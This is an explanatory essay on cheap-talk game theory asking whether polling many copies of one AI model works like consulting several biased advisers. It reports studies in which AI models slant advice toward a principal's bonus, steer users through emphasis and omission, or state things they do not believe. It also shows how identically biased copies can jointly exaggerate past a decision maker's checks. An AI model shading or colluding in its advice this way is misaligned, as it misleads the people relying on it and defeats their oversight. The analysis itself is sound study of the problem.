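# Does asking many copies of one AI model work like consulting several biased experts?

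## What does one biased adviser hide, and what is a copy of an AI model?

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be verified by the listener. Most advice fits that description. Economists use the theory of cheap talk to study how much a decision maker can learn from an adviser who knows more about the matter but would prefer a different decision. They have found that a decision maker can sometimes learn the whole truth from several self-interested advisers, provided their interests differ. This result is relevant to people who take advice from AI models. An AI model here means a trained system with fixed weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. It costs little to put the same question to a model a hundred times and take the majority or average answer. Whether this practice, called polling here, amounts to consulting a hundred advisers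 depends on what a single adviser holds back and on what the hundred runs have in common.

Suppose an official must decide what share of a flood-defence fund to spend this year, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The right share depends on river surveys and repair reports that the official has no time to read. An AI model has read them, but it is biased towards spending. The share that best serves the model's objective is always about eight percentage points higher than the right one. This bias might come from training, or from instructions a contractor wrote into the software the official uses. The official knows about the bias but still asks the model for advice.

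### The game with one adviser

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an official can learn. In the simplest version of their game, the right figure x, which economists call the state, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser sees x and sends a message. The decision maker sees only the message and chooses a figure a. The decision maker's loss is (a − x)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser's loss is (a − x − b)², which is smallest when a = x + b. The bias b is the gap between the figure the adviser wants and the figure best for the decision maker. For the official's AI model, b = 1/12, or about 0.083, and both sides know it. An AI model "wants" x + b in the sense that its messages tend to push the decision there, whether or not it has desires.

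Neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. In an equilibrium, each side does the best it can given the other's strategy. The adviser knows how the decision maker will respond to each message and sends the one that brings the decision closest to x + b. The decision maker knows which messages the adviser sends in which states and uses the message received to make the best guess at x.

Full revelation, an equilibrium in which the decision maker always learns the true state, is impossible here. If the official took reports at face value, then at x = 0.5 the model would do best to report 0.583. If the official subtracted 1/12 from every report, the model would do best to add 2/12, and it could offset any other fixed correction in the same way. If each state had its own message, in any language, the model at 0.5 could still send the message for 0.583.

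This argument needs a state that can vary by small amounts. *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a case with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. An adviser with a bias of 3/16 still gains by reporting the next state up. But a model with the official's b of 1/12 would overshoot its own target by 1/6 if it did that, and would miss by only 1/12 if it were honest. So a small bias may do no harm when the possible answers are few and far apart.

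What can the adviser credibly convey when the state is continuous? Suppose the official responds to some message with a low figure and to another with a high one. The model prefers whichever is nearer to x + b, so there is a single cut-off state below which it always goes for the low figure and above which it always goes for the high one. The official who hears the "low" message can conclude that x is below the cut-off, and nothing finer. The same holds for every pair of neighbouring figures, so the range from 0 to 1 falls into intervals and the adviser reports only which interval x is in. Nor can the intervals be very fine. The cut-off lies between the two figures, and the halfway point between them has to sit b above the cut-off, which forces the figures to be at least 2b apart. (Crawford and Sobel's own proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori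 (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

For b = 1/12 the calculation is short. Let there be one break, at c. An official who learns only that x is in a given interval does best to choose its midpoint, so the two possible figures are c/2 and (1 + c)/2. At x = c the model must be indifferent between them, which means that its favourite figure, c + 1/12, lies exactly halfway:

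c + 1/12 = (1 + 2c)/4, so c = 1/3.

The model's message amounts to "low" when x is below 1/3 and "high" when it is above, and the official spends 1/6 or 2/3 of the fund, respectively. With any number of breaks, the same indifference condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Here 4b is 1/3, so a third interval doesn't fit: even if the shortest had length 0, the other two would have lengths 1/3 and 2/3 and fill the whole range.

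The official's expected loss depends on the lengths of the two intervals. Within an interval of length L, the average squared distance from the midpoint is L²/12. Since x falls in that interval with probability L, the interval contributes L³/12 to the expected loss. The two intervals together give (1/27 + 8/27)/12 = 1/36, about 0.028. With no advice, the official would choose 1/2 and have an expected loss of 1/12, about 0.083, so the biased model removes two thirds of the expected loss.

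An adviser with a smaller bias reveals more. At b = 1/40, each interval is 0.1 longer than the last, so four fit, with lengths 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The expected loss drops to 0.0083.

| Bias b | Intervals | Breaks | Decision maker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |
| 1/12 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.028 |
| 1/40 | 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0083 |
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |

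So the adviser hides detail without having to say anything false. It hides most of that detail at the high end, where an adviser who always wants more is hardest to believe.

The table shows the most informative equilibrium for each bias. There are also less informative ones, including "babbling", in which the adviser's messages are unrelated to x and the decision maker rightly ignores them. Economists usually focus on the most informative one, partly because both sides prefer it before the adviser has seen x. With squared losses, as Wolitzky sets out, the adviser's expected loss is the decision maker's plus b². In the running example, this is 5/144, about 0.035, whereas with complete honesty the adviser's loss would be only b², about 0.007. The model would therefore gain by committing to honesty before reading the surveys, but the official knows that once it has read them, it gains by shading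 the answer.

### AI models in the adviser's seat

This game describes advice from an AI model only if the model has a bias and uses its messages the way the theory predicts.

There is fair evidence on the first point. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight AI models how much of an investment a fictional company should cut, on a scale from 0 (fund it fully) to 1 (cut it all). The experiment varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and whether the company was about to miss the earnings target on which the chief executive's bonus depended. When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cuts 0.081 larger, which happens to be almost exactly the official's b. The reporting line doesn't explain all of that increase, since models reporting to the auditor also recommended cuts 0.043 larger. The difference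 between the two increases is only marginally significant. A follow-up that held the reporting line fixed is more persuasive. Recommended cuts rose by 0.122 when the supervisor would get the bonus and by 0.042 when a fellow executive would. Three of the eight models showed no significant effect.

A prompt can also create a bias. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI models instructed to persuade used superlatives for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, which they described flatly and with caveats. Models without that instruction described both kinds alike. Even the models instructed to persuade rarely made things up. As in the theory, they steered users mostly through emphasis and omission.

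The second condition looks weaker. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight AI models into exactly this game, told them x, b and the payoffs, and collected their messages. The models did not report intervals. They announced x + b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports lay within 0.002 of that sum, and a decision maker who knows the habit can subtract b and recover x. On a scale where 0 means that the messages carry no information and 1 means full revelation, the models scored about 0.82 at b = 0.12, against 0.18 in the best equilibrium. (These pooled figures leave out one model that often broke the required format.)

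This is not evidence of honesty. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, the four reasoning models in the group could often state the correct ones, and the best of them did so in 84 to 99% of messages. Vagueness also would not have helped them, because the decision maker was a statistical procedure that estimated what each message meant from the logged messages. With that kind of decision maker, an adviser who reveals everything loses less than one who reports intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show what these models would do where vagueness would help them.

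Training on reward is one way an adviser could come to respond to the listener's corrections. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied an adviser that learns by trial and error from its payoffs, facing a decision maker who always understands its current habits. When the adviser is biased, no way of speaking is stable, including the interval equilibria. In simulations, the adviser lumped the high states together and kept inflating its reports of the low ones. Its language never settled, but the decision maker could interpret its reports well at each moment, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel. The learner was a simple table of estimated payoffs, much simpler than a language model, so the result shows little more than a possibility.

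The interval equilibrium is therefore best treated as a benchmark for an adviser and a decision maker who each fully anticipate the other. An official might avoid it by testing the AI model on questions with known answers, measuring its bias and subtracting that from its advice. This could work if the model's weights are fixed and its bias stays the same. But in So and Imas's main experiment, changing two sentences of the instructions and the named recipient of the advice changed how the models responded to the bonus, which suggests that a correction measured in one setting may be wrong in another.

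The other way out is to find a second adviser with a different bias, ideally a small one in the opposite direction, as Lu (2017) recommends in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*. The theory of several advisers grew out of work on legislative committees in the late 1980s, when political scientists asked what a legislature can learn from specialist members who have their own policy preferences. A legislature usually has members who lean both ways, but it is much less clear that a hundred runs of one AI model give an official advisers with opposing biases.

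### What a copy is

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) separate three things people may mean by "the" AI they are talking to, and ask which of them, if any, might count as a mind. The model is the architecture together with its weights. A physical instance is a piece of hardware that runs the model for a time. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. For polling, a copy is close to a virtual instance. It is one separate run of the model, with its own context and random sampling. Hardware is a poor guide to the number of copies, because one chip can serve many conversations at once and one conversation can pass through several data centres.

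Copies of a model share the same weights, and therefore the knowledge, gaps in knowledge, habits of reasoning and leanings that training put there. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said that every server there loads the same model file from a frozen original and runs the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Copies also usually share a prompt, since polling means asking the same question. Two runs under one brand name are not always copies, however, because some services route a conversation between different models.

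Copies of one model differ partly by chance. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from everything in its context so far, and the software draws one at random. Two copies with the same prompt begin with the same probabilities, at least in principle, but they may draw different tokens. Each copy then continues from what it has written, so a different early choice can lead the two through different reasoning to different answers. The user can also make copies differ by changing the context, for example by supplying another document, assigning another role or reordering the evidence. So and Imas ran each combination of model and conditions 40 times, as separate calls with no shared memory, so each call was a copy in the sense used here. Calls within a combination differed only in their random draws,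 while the context also varied between combinations.

### An incentive to mislead and an honest mistake

Suppose the right share is 0.60 and the AI model answers 0.70. It may have estimated the share correctly from the surveys and then raised its answer, or it may have misread a survey and reported its estimate unchanged. The official's loss is the same either way, but the two problems need different remedies.

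Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on this distinction. They first asked an AI model about a fact in a setting that gave it a reason to say something false. Then they asked about the fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a false belief as inaccuracy and a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the lying rates are of little use today. But the finding shows that accuracy can rise without honesty rising too, so a more capable adviser is not automatically a less biased one.

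The test counts explicit falsehoods but not omissions, so an adviser who truthfully says "above 1/3" and stops there would pass it. A more basic problem, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out, is that researchers have no working definition of a system's honesty when they cannot tell what it assesses to be true. An official who sees only a single answer of 0.70 cannot tell this either.

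Polling many copies affects the two faults differently. If the misreading was an accident of sampling, most other copies will avoid it, and a majority vote or an average will remove it. If it comes from the weights, for example because the model learned from an outdated flood map, most copies will repeat it, and adding copies will not help. A shared bias also survives averaging. If every copy reports x + 1/12 plus random noise, the average of a hundred reports will be close to x + 1/12, so the official gets no closer to x than with a single noiseless report. Rival human advisers, however, do more than average out one another's errors. Each has to consider what the others will say, which can change what it is in their interest to say. Whether copies can change one another's incentives in this way is a separate question from whether they cancel one another's mistakes.

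## How do advisers with different biases reveal the truth?

Suppose the official consults both the AI model and a treasury analyst who has read the same surveys and repair reports. The analyst's bias is −1/12, equal and opposite to the model's, so the analyst always wants to spend about eight percentage points less of the flood-defence fund than is right. The official knows both biases. If consulted alone, the analyst is exactly as useful as the model. There is still one break, at 2/3 instead of 1/3, and the expected loss is again about 0.028.

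*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two advisers in turn, with the second hearing the first's advice. It finds that opposing biases make it worth consulting both. The decision maker can use this opposition in several ways, some of which reveal far more than others but also require more of the decision maker.

### Two breaks instead of one

The simplest way is for the official to ask the model only whether x is low and the analyst only whether x is high. In equilibrium, the model answers "low" when x is below 2/9, and the analyst answers "high" when x is above 7/9. The official then picks the midpoint of the remaining interval, which is 1/9, 1/2 or 8/9.

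These breaks pass the indifference test from the single-adviser game. At x = 2/9 the model's favourite figure is 2/9 + 1/12 = 11/36, exactly halfway between 1/9 and 1/2. At x = 7/9 the analyst's favourite is 7/9 − 1/12 = 25/36, exactly halfway between 1/2 and 8/9. The intervals have lengths 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, so the expected loss is

(8 + 125 + 8)/(729 × 12) ≈ 0.016,

against 0.028 with either adviser alone.

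The model's break at 2/9 holds only because the analyst has one at 7/9, and the analyst's break depends on the model's in the same way. If the analyst said nothing, "not low" would cover everything from 2/9 to 1, and the official would respond with the midpoint, 0.61. At x = 0.25, the model's favourite is 0.33. The truthful message, "not low", would overshoot that by 0.28, while a false "low" would undershoot it by only 0.22, so the model would say "low" and its break would not hold. Because the analyst speaks up above 7/9, the official's response to "not low" falls to 1/2. That is only 0.17 from the model's favourite, so the model tells the truth.

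### Corrections that count only against interest

The official can learn much more by letting the advisers name exact figures. The model names a figure first, and the analyst then either agrees or names another. The official accepts the analyst's correction unless the analyst would prefer it even if the model's figure were correct.

If the model correctly reports a share of m, the analyst would prefer any share between m − 1/6 and m to m itself. The official therefore ignores corrections in that range and accepts all others. Suppose the right share is 0.50 and the model reports it. The analyst would like 0.417, but the official would ignore that correction. The nearest lower share the official would accept is 0.333, which is no better for the analyst than 0.50, so the analyst agrees with the model.

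Now suppose the model names 0.55. The band runs from 0.383 to 0.55, so the analyst can name 0.383, which is much closer to the analyst's target of 0.417 than 0.55 is. The official spends 0.383, which is 0.2 below the model's target of 0.583. If the model had been honest, spending would have been only 0.083 below that target.

This works as long as the analyst can make an acceptable correction below the model's figure. When the right share, x, is under 1/6, the model could exaggerate a little and the analyst couldn't correct it, because the correction would have to be negative. The model therefore reveals only that x is below 1/6 in those cases, but the official learns x exactly in all others. The overall expected loss falls to about 0.0004.

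Krishna and Morgan proved that no equilibrium reveals every state when each adviser speaks once, in turn, but that allowing a rebuttal can make full revelation possible. In the running example, the model would speak first, then the analyst, then the model again. If the right share is 1/2 or more, the model names it and the analyst checks it as before. If it is lower, the model passes and the analyst names a figure. The model may then object, but the official ignores any objection less than 1/6 above the analyst's figure. A low share leaves plenty of room for a higher objection. For example, if the right share is 0.10 and the analyst says 0.05, the model will answer 0.217, which is worse for the analyst than if he had said 0.10.

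The official has to ignore a wider band of corrections as the advisers' biases grow. Advisers with biases of 0.3 and −0.3 would each be useless alone, but together they can reveal every state above 0.6, even without any rebuttal. Once an adviser's bias reaches 1/2, the band is as wide as the whole range, so no correction from that adviser can count as going against its interest. If only one adviser is this biased, the official can have it speak first and the other check it. The scheme fails if both are, because neither can check the other.

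Even with moderate advisers, the official's way of interpreting objections is never tested against evidence, because nobody objects in equilibrium. When the model did exaggerate in the example above, the correction punished it but left the official at 0.383 instead of the right figure, 0.50.

Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, raised a similar objection for advisers who report at the same time. Such advisers can fully reveal the truth without any rebuttal if their biases are opposed and the sizes add up to no more than half the range. Here they add up to only 1/6. But if the official hears 0.55 from the model and 0.50 from the analyst, any response between 0.383 and 0.667 would reward one of them for lying, so the official has to pick a figure outside that range, far from both reports. If advisers sometimes misread a survey, the natural response is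 a figure between the two reports, and then each adviser gains by slightly distorting its report. Battaglini proved that, when the decision is a single number, even a tiny chance of such mistakes rules out truthful reporting by both advisers.

### Two issues at once

Battaglini (2002) showed that when a decision has two parts, two advisers can, in theory, almost always reveal everything, however large their conflict with the decision maker.

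In the easy case, one adviser is biased only about flood walls and another only about pumps. The official follows the first adviser on the pump budget and the second on the wall budget. Each adviser controls only the figure on which it agrees with the official, so it has no reason to lie.

Battaglini realised that measuring the decision along different axes turns almost any pair of biases into this easy case. Let w be the budget for walls and p the budget for pumps, in millions of pounds, and let the right decision be w = 10, p = 6. The AI model is biased towards spending 2 more on walls and 1 more on pumps, a bias of (2, 1). The second adviser is now an engineer with a bias of (1, 2). Both advisers are therefore biased towards overspending on both items. Everyone's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their own preferred one.

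The model's preferences match the official's only on changes that trade 1 of spending on walls for 2 on pumps, because that direction, (−1, 2), is at right angles to the model's bias. The official wants the model's report to move the decision only along this direction, so the engineer's report has to fix the value of 2w + p. Likewise, the model's report should fix the value of w + 2p, so that the engineer's report can move the decision only along the direction where the engineer's preferences match the official's.

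So the engineer reports 2w + p = 26 and the model reports w + 2p = 22. The official solves the two equations and gets w = 10 and p = 6.

If the engineer is honest, the model cannot reduce its loss by lying. The model's favourite decision is (12, 7), so honesty gives it a loss of 2² + 1² = 5. If it reports 25 instead of 22, the engineer's equation still holds, so the official arrives at w = 9, p = 8, and the model's loss is 3² + 1² = 10. If it reports 19, the official arrives at (11, 4), and the loss is again 10. A misreport of size t gives the model a loss of 5 + 5t²/9, which is smallest at t = 0. The same formula holds for the engineer's misreports. Each adviser does best by being honest when the other is, because the other's report limits the official to a line, and the right decision is the point on that line closest to the adviser's own favourite.

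The size of the biases doesn't matter. A model with a bias of (200, 100) would have the same line and the same best reply. But the biases must be linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. If the engineer's bias were (4, 2) or (−2, −1), both advisers would be trustworthy along the same direction, and neither could be trusted about 2w + p. When the decision is a single number, any two biases are multiples of each other, so the official had to rely on penalties in that case.

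The two-issue equilibrium needs no penalties. Every pair of reports points to some possible decision, so an honest mistake only shifts the outcome a little. The equilibrium is also collusion-proof when losses are squared distances. Both advisers would much prefer the decision (11.5, 7.5), which would cut each one's loss from 5 to 0.5. That would require the engineer to report 30.5 and the model to report 26.5. But if the engineer reports 30.5, the model does even better by reporting 25.6, which gives the engineer a reason to back away from 30.5. The only pair of reports that neither adviser wants to change is the honest one.

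The timing of the reports matters more. If the engineer hears the model's report before speaking, the model can gain by reporting 26 instead of 22. The engineer's best response is then 29.2, which moves the decision to (10.8, 7.6) and reduces the model's loss to 1.8 and the engineer's to 0.2. Battaglini showed that the construction still works when the reports are made in sequence if the two biases are at right angles, but these are not.

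### When the range has edges

In Battaglini's model, the state can lie anywhere on an infinite plane, but real budgets are limited. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed sum among education, the military and health care. A left-wing analyst favours education and a right-wing analyst favours the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker would take the military figure from the left-wing analyst and the education figure from the right-wing one. But if the left-wing analyst reports 60% for the military and the right-wing analyst reports 70% for education, the total exceeds the budget. The policymaker then knows that at least one analyst lied, but not which, and still has to divide the money.

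Suppose the two advisers' reports imply different states, and the policymaker can't tell which adviser lied. To deter both from lying, the policymaker needs a feasible decision that would leave the liar no better off than if they had told the truth, whichever adviser it was. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that full revelation is possible exactly when such a decision exists for every pair of states.

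Full revelation is always possible if the biases are small enough. It is enough for their sizes to add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two states. For larger biases, the answer depends on the shape of the set of possible states. If the states form a disc of radius 1, full revelation requires that neither bias be longer than 1, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. If the states form a square with sides of length 1, full revelation is always possible when the advisers push in the same direction as each other on each issue, because one corner is the worst outcome for both and can serve as the penalty for any disagreement. If they push in opposite directions on at least one issue, full revelation is impossible once either adviser's bias exceeds 1/2 on both issues. When both biases are large enough, extra rounds of talk don't make full revelation possible.

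The size of the advisers' biases can still matter when a decision involves several issues. If the range of possible values is bounded, advisers biased in different directions can reveal everything only if their biases are not too large, just as with a single number.

Full revelation is harder to achieve if two nearly identical reports must always lead to nearly the same decision, as they should if advisers can be slightly mistaken. Ambrus and Takahashi showed that when the possible states form a disc, or any other flat range with a smooth edge, no equilibrium of this kind reveals everything if the advisers have even slight biases that point in different directions. The failure occurs near the edge, where a small lie can push the implied state out of the range. But under mild conditions, two advisers whose biases are not exactly opposite can always convey something useful, even when the biases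 are enormous.

### What people do in the laboratory

*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested the two-issue construction on 492 students in Taiwan. The hidden state had two parts, left or right and up or down, and the decision maker chose one of the four combinations. A correct choice earned the decision maker 50 points and each adviser 20, but in every state each adviser could earn more from some wrong choice. In theory, one adviser should reveal left or right, the other should reveal up or down, and the decision maker should combine the two.

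Over the last 30 of 50 rounds, decision makers chose correctly 48% of the time with two advisers and 39% with one, compared with 25% for guessing. In another version, each adviser's interest on its own part of the state matched the decision maker's regardless of what the other adviser did. Decision makers in that version chose correctly 73% of the time with two advisers and 45% with one. A second adviser therefore helped in both versions, but the results fell well short of full revelation.

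Much of the shortfall came from conflicting recommendations. Each adviser could recommend any of the four combinations, and decision makers did not know how to interpret two that disagreed. When Lai and colleagues let the first adviser say only "left" or "right" and the second only "up" or "down", accuracy in the basic game rose from 48% to 84%.

The experimenters then removed one of the four states, right-down, which gave the range the kind of edge that Ambrus and Takahashi describe. If one adviser said "right" and the other said "down", at least one of them had to be lying. To deter such lies, the decision maker would have to answer with left-up, which neither message supports, at least 80% of the time, but decision makers did so only 21% of the time. Advisers took advantage of this. In the left-down state, the share of first advisers who truthfully said "left" fell from 89% to 40%. Accuracy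 fell from 84% to 67%, even though there was one fewer state to confuse. This is direct evidence that people don't impose the odd penalties that some of the equilibria depend on.

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, avoided edges by placing the state on two circles, one for each issue. The decision maker picked one of 360 points on each circle, which gave 129,600 possible combinations. The 249 New York University students in the experiment played as both advisers and decision makers. The advisers' biases were always at right angles and about 60 degrees in size. The main treatments differed only in how the biases lined up with the two circles.

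| Biases of the two advisers (degrees) | Share of the possible gain from advice that decision makers achieved |
|---|---|
| (0, 60) and (60, 0) | 77% |
| (−30, 50) and (50, 30) | 56% |
| (−45, 45) and (45, 45) | 39% |

In the treatment in the first row, each adviser is unbiased on one circle, so the decision maker only has to follow the unbiased adviser for each circle. Almost a quarter of the choices in that treatment matched the state exactly, compared with one in 665 in the other two treatments combined.

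In every treatment, the advisers mostly exaggerated in the direction of their own bias. A decision maker can decode this, so the advisers were not the main problem. In the last row, for example, suppose the true state is (100, 200). The first adviser exaggerates by 40 degrees on each circle and reports (60, 240), while the second exaggerates by 20 and reports (120, 220). On the second circle, both exaggerate in the same direction, so the 20-degree gap between their reports is how much more the first adviser exaggerated. On the first circle, they exaggerate in opposite directions, so the 60-degree gap is the sum of their exaggerations. The exaggerations must therefore be 40 and 20 degrees, and removing them from the reports gives the true state.

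Decision makers instead treated each circle as a separate problem. They averaged the reports when the advisers' biases ran in opposite directions and subtracted something when both ran in the same direction. Vespa and Wilson estimated how much weight subjects put on the information from the other circle. In the last row of the table, the correct weight is −0.5, but the estimates were 0.02 and −0.05. Noise in the advisers' exaggerations explains at most half of the lost accuracy, and most of the rest comes from neglecting the other circle. A decision maker who knows the biases could do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, so this part of the failure looks easier to fix than the problem with penalties.

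### What the results require

The constructions in this section share three requirements.

- The biases must differ. They must be opposed when the decision is a single number, and linearly independent when there are two issues. Biases that are only slightly different satisfy the theorem but are a poor bargain in practice. If the engineer's bias were (2, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), an error of 0.1 in the model's report would move the pump budget by a full £1 million.
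- The decision maker must know the biases. With two issues and no edges the directions are enough, and Battaglini notes that the advisers need not know each other's favourite decisions. But suppose the official thinks the model's bias is (2, 1) when it is really (2, 0). The model can then move the decision from (10, 6) to (10.4, 5.2) to its own benefit. When the decision is a single number, the official also needs the size of each bias, to know which corrections to ignore.
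- The advisers must choose separately, each taking the other's report as given. With walls and pumps, the plan to reach (11.5, 7.5) collapsed only because each adviser wanted to depart from it. One party writing both reports could carry it out. The official would lose 4.5, and nothing in the two reports would look wrong.

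## What happens when all the advisers have the same bias?

Suppose the treasury analyst leaves, and the official replaces him with a consultant who works for the same contractor that wrote the AI model's instructions. The consultant has read the surveys and, like the model, is always biased toward spending 1/12 more of the flood-defence fund than is right. The official knows both biases. A second copy of the model would also have this bias, but it may not choose its answers separately from the first copy, as a second person would.

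If the consultant hears the model's advice before speaking, the official learns no more than they would from the model alone. If the two report separately, the official can in theory learn the exact figure every time, but small changes in the situation can easily undo this result.

### When one adviser hears the other

Krishna and Morgan proved that when two advisers are biased in the same direction and speak in turn, the official does no better than by asking the less biased one alone. Their proof covers monotonic equilibria, in which the official never chooses a lower figure when the right figure is higher.

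The consultant does not want to correct the model's exaggeration. Suppose the official had a way of questioning the two that always revealed the state, x. When x is 0.50, the model could answer as if x were 0.55, which would leave the consultant with the same replies available as when x really is 0.55. In that state, the consultant wants 0.633 but accepts a decision of 0.55, so none of those replies can lead to a decision between 0.55 and 0.717, which would be closer to 0.633. When x is 0.50, however, the consultant wants 0.583. A decision of 0.55 misses that by only 0.033, and every other available decision misses it by more. The consultant therefore goes along with the model, and both get a decision closer to what they want than 0.50.

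The same reasoning limits how finely the two advisers can divide x into intervals. If both preferred the higher figure at the cut-off between two neighbouring figures, the model could report an x just below the cut-off as if it were just above. The consultant would support this report, or would pick a figure in between that both still prefer to the lower one. So at each cut-off at least one adviser must be content with the lower figure, and that always includes the less biased one.

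With one adviser of bias b, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With two advisers consulted in turn, each interval must be at least 4b longer, where b is the smaller of their biases. For b = 1/12, still only one break is possible, at 1/3 or lower. The official's expected loss is lowest with the break at 1/3, because a lower break makes the intervals more unequal. That loss is 0.028, the same as with the model alone. If the consultant's bias were 1/40, the official could reduce the loss to 0.0083, but could do as well with the consultant alone.

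### Acting on the lowest report

Now suppose the model and the consultant each report without hearing the other. The official decides to spend the lower of the two figures.

If x is 0.50 and the consultant reports 0.50, the model gains nothing by reporting 0.58, because the official will still spend 0.50. A report below 0.50 would lower spending, moving it further from the model's target. So the model can do no better than report 0.50, and the same is true of the consultant. The official learns x exactly in every state and loses nothing.

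As Battaglini notes, this works for any two advisers who lean the same way, however large their biases. It also doesn't require the extreme penalties that opposed advisers do. When two advisers who both want more spending disagree, the lower report is more believable, and the official never spends an amount that neither recommended.

Ambrus and Takahashi proved that the idea extends to any number of issues and to a set of possible states of any shape, as long as the biases point in exactly the same direction. The decision maker believes whichever report is less far in that direction. Suppose both advisers have a bias of (2, 1) on flood walls and pumps, and the right budgets are w = 10 and p = 6. The official calculates 2w + p for each report and acts on the one with the lower total. If one adviser reports honestly, its total is 26. If the other reports its favourite budgets, (12, 7), its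 total is 31 and the official ignores it. If it reports (9, 7) instead, its total is 25 and the official believes it, but that decision is further from (12, 7) than the honest one. The same is true of any report with a total below 26.

### Exaggerating together

The rule protects the official if one adviser exaggerates, but not if both do. If x is again 0.50 and both advisers report 0.583, the lower report is 0.583, so the official spends exactly what each adviser wants. Each adviser's loss falls from b², about 0.007, to zero.

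Neither adviser has to trust the other to stick to this joint deviation, because if the model went back to reporting 0.50, the official would spend 0.50, a worse outcome under the model's bias. The advisers with *different* biases on walls and pumps could not sustain such a plan.

Battaglini made this contrast precise by defining a collusion-proof equilibrium. If the decision maker's way of responding to reports is held fixed, the advisers are left playing a game with each other. The original equilibrium is collusion-proof if this game has no other equilibrium that makes at least one adviser better off and neither worse off. The lowest-report equilibrium is not collusion-proof. At x = 0.50, it is an equilibrium of the advisers' game for both to report the same figure, for *any* figure up to 0.583. Honestly reporting 0.50 is one of these equilibria, but both advisers are best off when they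 report 0.583.

The advisers may not even need to discuss exaggerating. If the consultant reports x or less, the decision is the same whether the model reports x or x + 1/12. If the consultant reports anything higher, reporting x + 1/12 leads to a better decision for the model. Exaggerating by exactly b therefore never makes the outcome worse for an adviser and sometimes makes it better, so an adviser who is unsure what the other will say has good reason to do it.

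If the advisers' biases differ in size, the official overspends by the smaller bias. With biases of 1/40 and 1/12, the advisers would report x + 0.025 and x + 0.083, and the official would overspend by 0.025.

When the advisers have identical biases, no rule that survives joint deviations can beat consulting a single adviser. Acting together, the advisers can obtain any figure that some combination of reports would lead the official to choose, and they agree on which of these figures is best. Once they have it, no adviser can gain by changing a report, because no other available figure suits them better. A collusion-proof equilibrium is therefore one in which the official already chooses, in every state, the available figure closest to x + b, which is also the definition of an equilibrium with one adviser. For b = 1/12, the official's expected loss is at least 0.028, whether two identical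 advisers report or a hundred.

Advisers with different biases are not restricted in this way. Lu (2018), in *Monotonic Cheap Talk*, uses a stricter definition of collusion-proof, under which no group of advisers can change their reports so that every member gains, whether or not they would all stick to the change. Lu studies equilibria in which a higher message from any adviser always raises the decision, and shows that they can meet this standard when the advisers can be ranked by bias. For example, suppose the model reports only whether x is below 2/9, and the treasury analyst, whose bias is −1/12, reports only whether x is above 7/9. If the official chooses 1/2 when the model reports "low" and the analyst reports "high", which can't both be true, the advisers can't gain by colluding. Moving the decision from 1/2 to 8/9 would require a false "high" from the analyst, who doesn't want more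 spending. The official's loss is 0.016, which is lower than with any number of identical advisers who act together. Like all equilibria of this kind, though, the scheme falls well short of full revelation.

### Honest mistakes

The lowest-report rule can also fail when advisers never coordinate but sometimes misread a survey. In Battaglini's test, each adviser sees the true state with probability 1 − ε and an unrelated random figure with probability ε, and can't tell which it has seen. An equilibrium passes if it still holds for every sufficiently small ε.

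Suppose the official expects both advisers to be honest and hears 0.50 from one and 0.60 from the other. One of them has almost certainly misread something. If misreadings are spread evenly over the range, either adviser is equally likely to be wrong, so the best guess is about 0.55. Acting on the lower report no longer makes sense, because the disagreement is now evidence of a mistake rather than an exaggeration. But if the official averages the two reports, the model has a reason to exaggerate, as with opposed advisers. At x = 0.50, it can report 0.667 and get 0.583.

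The advisers might communicate less directly, so that each report narrows the state to a scattered set of figures and only the reports together identify a single figure. Battaglini showed that this also fails, at least if both biases are large enough.

The rule also gets worse as the number of advisers grows. Suppose a hundred honest advisers each report x with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05. The lowest report will on average be about 0.125 below x, so an official who acted on it would on average underspend by more than the 0.083 the rule was supposed to prevent.

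Lu's earlier paper, which recommends small and opposite biases, uses a broader test. Each adviser's observation is always close to the truth but may be slightly off, and the official's response to unexpected combinations of reports may also shift slightly. Such a shift can break the lowest-report equilibrium, because when the consultant is honest, the model does equally well by being honest or exaggerating. If the official moves even 0.001 towards the higher report, the model does better by exaggerating.

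For almost all preferences, the equilibria that pass divide the range into intervals, and only one adviser's message changes at each break. Lu calls these equilibria coordination-free. The interval above a break is longer than the one below it by four times the bias of the adviser whose message changes. If all the biases point upwards, the official does best when these increases in length are as small as possible, which means that the least biased adviser marks every break and the others say nothing useful.

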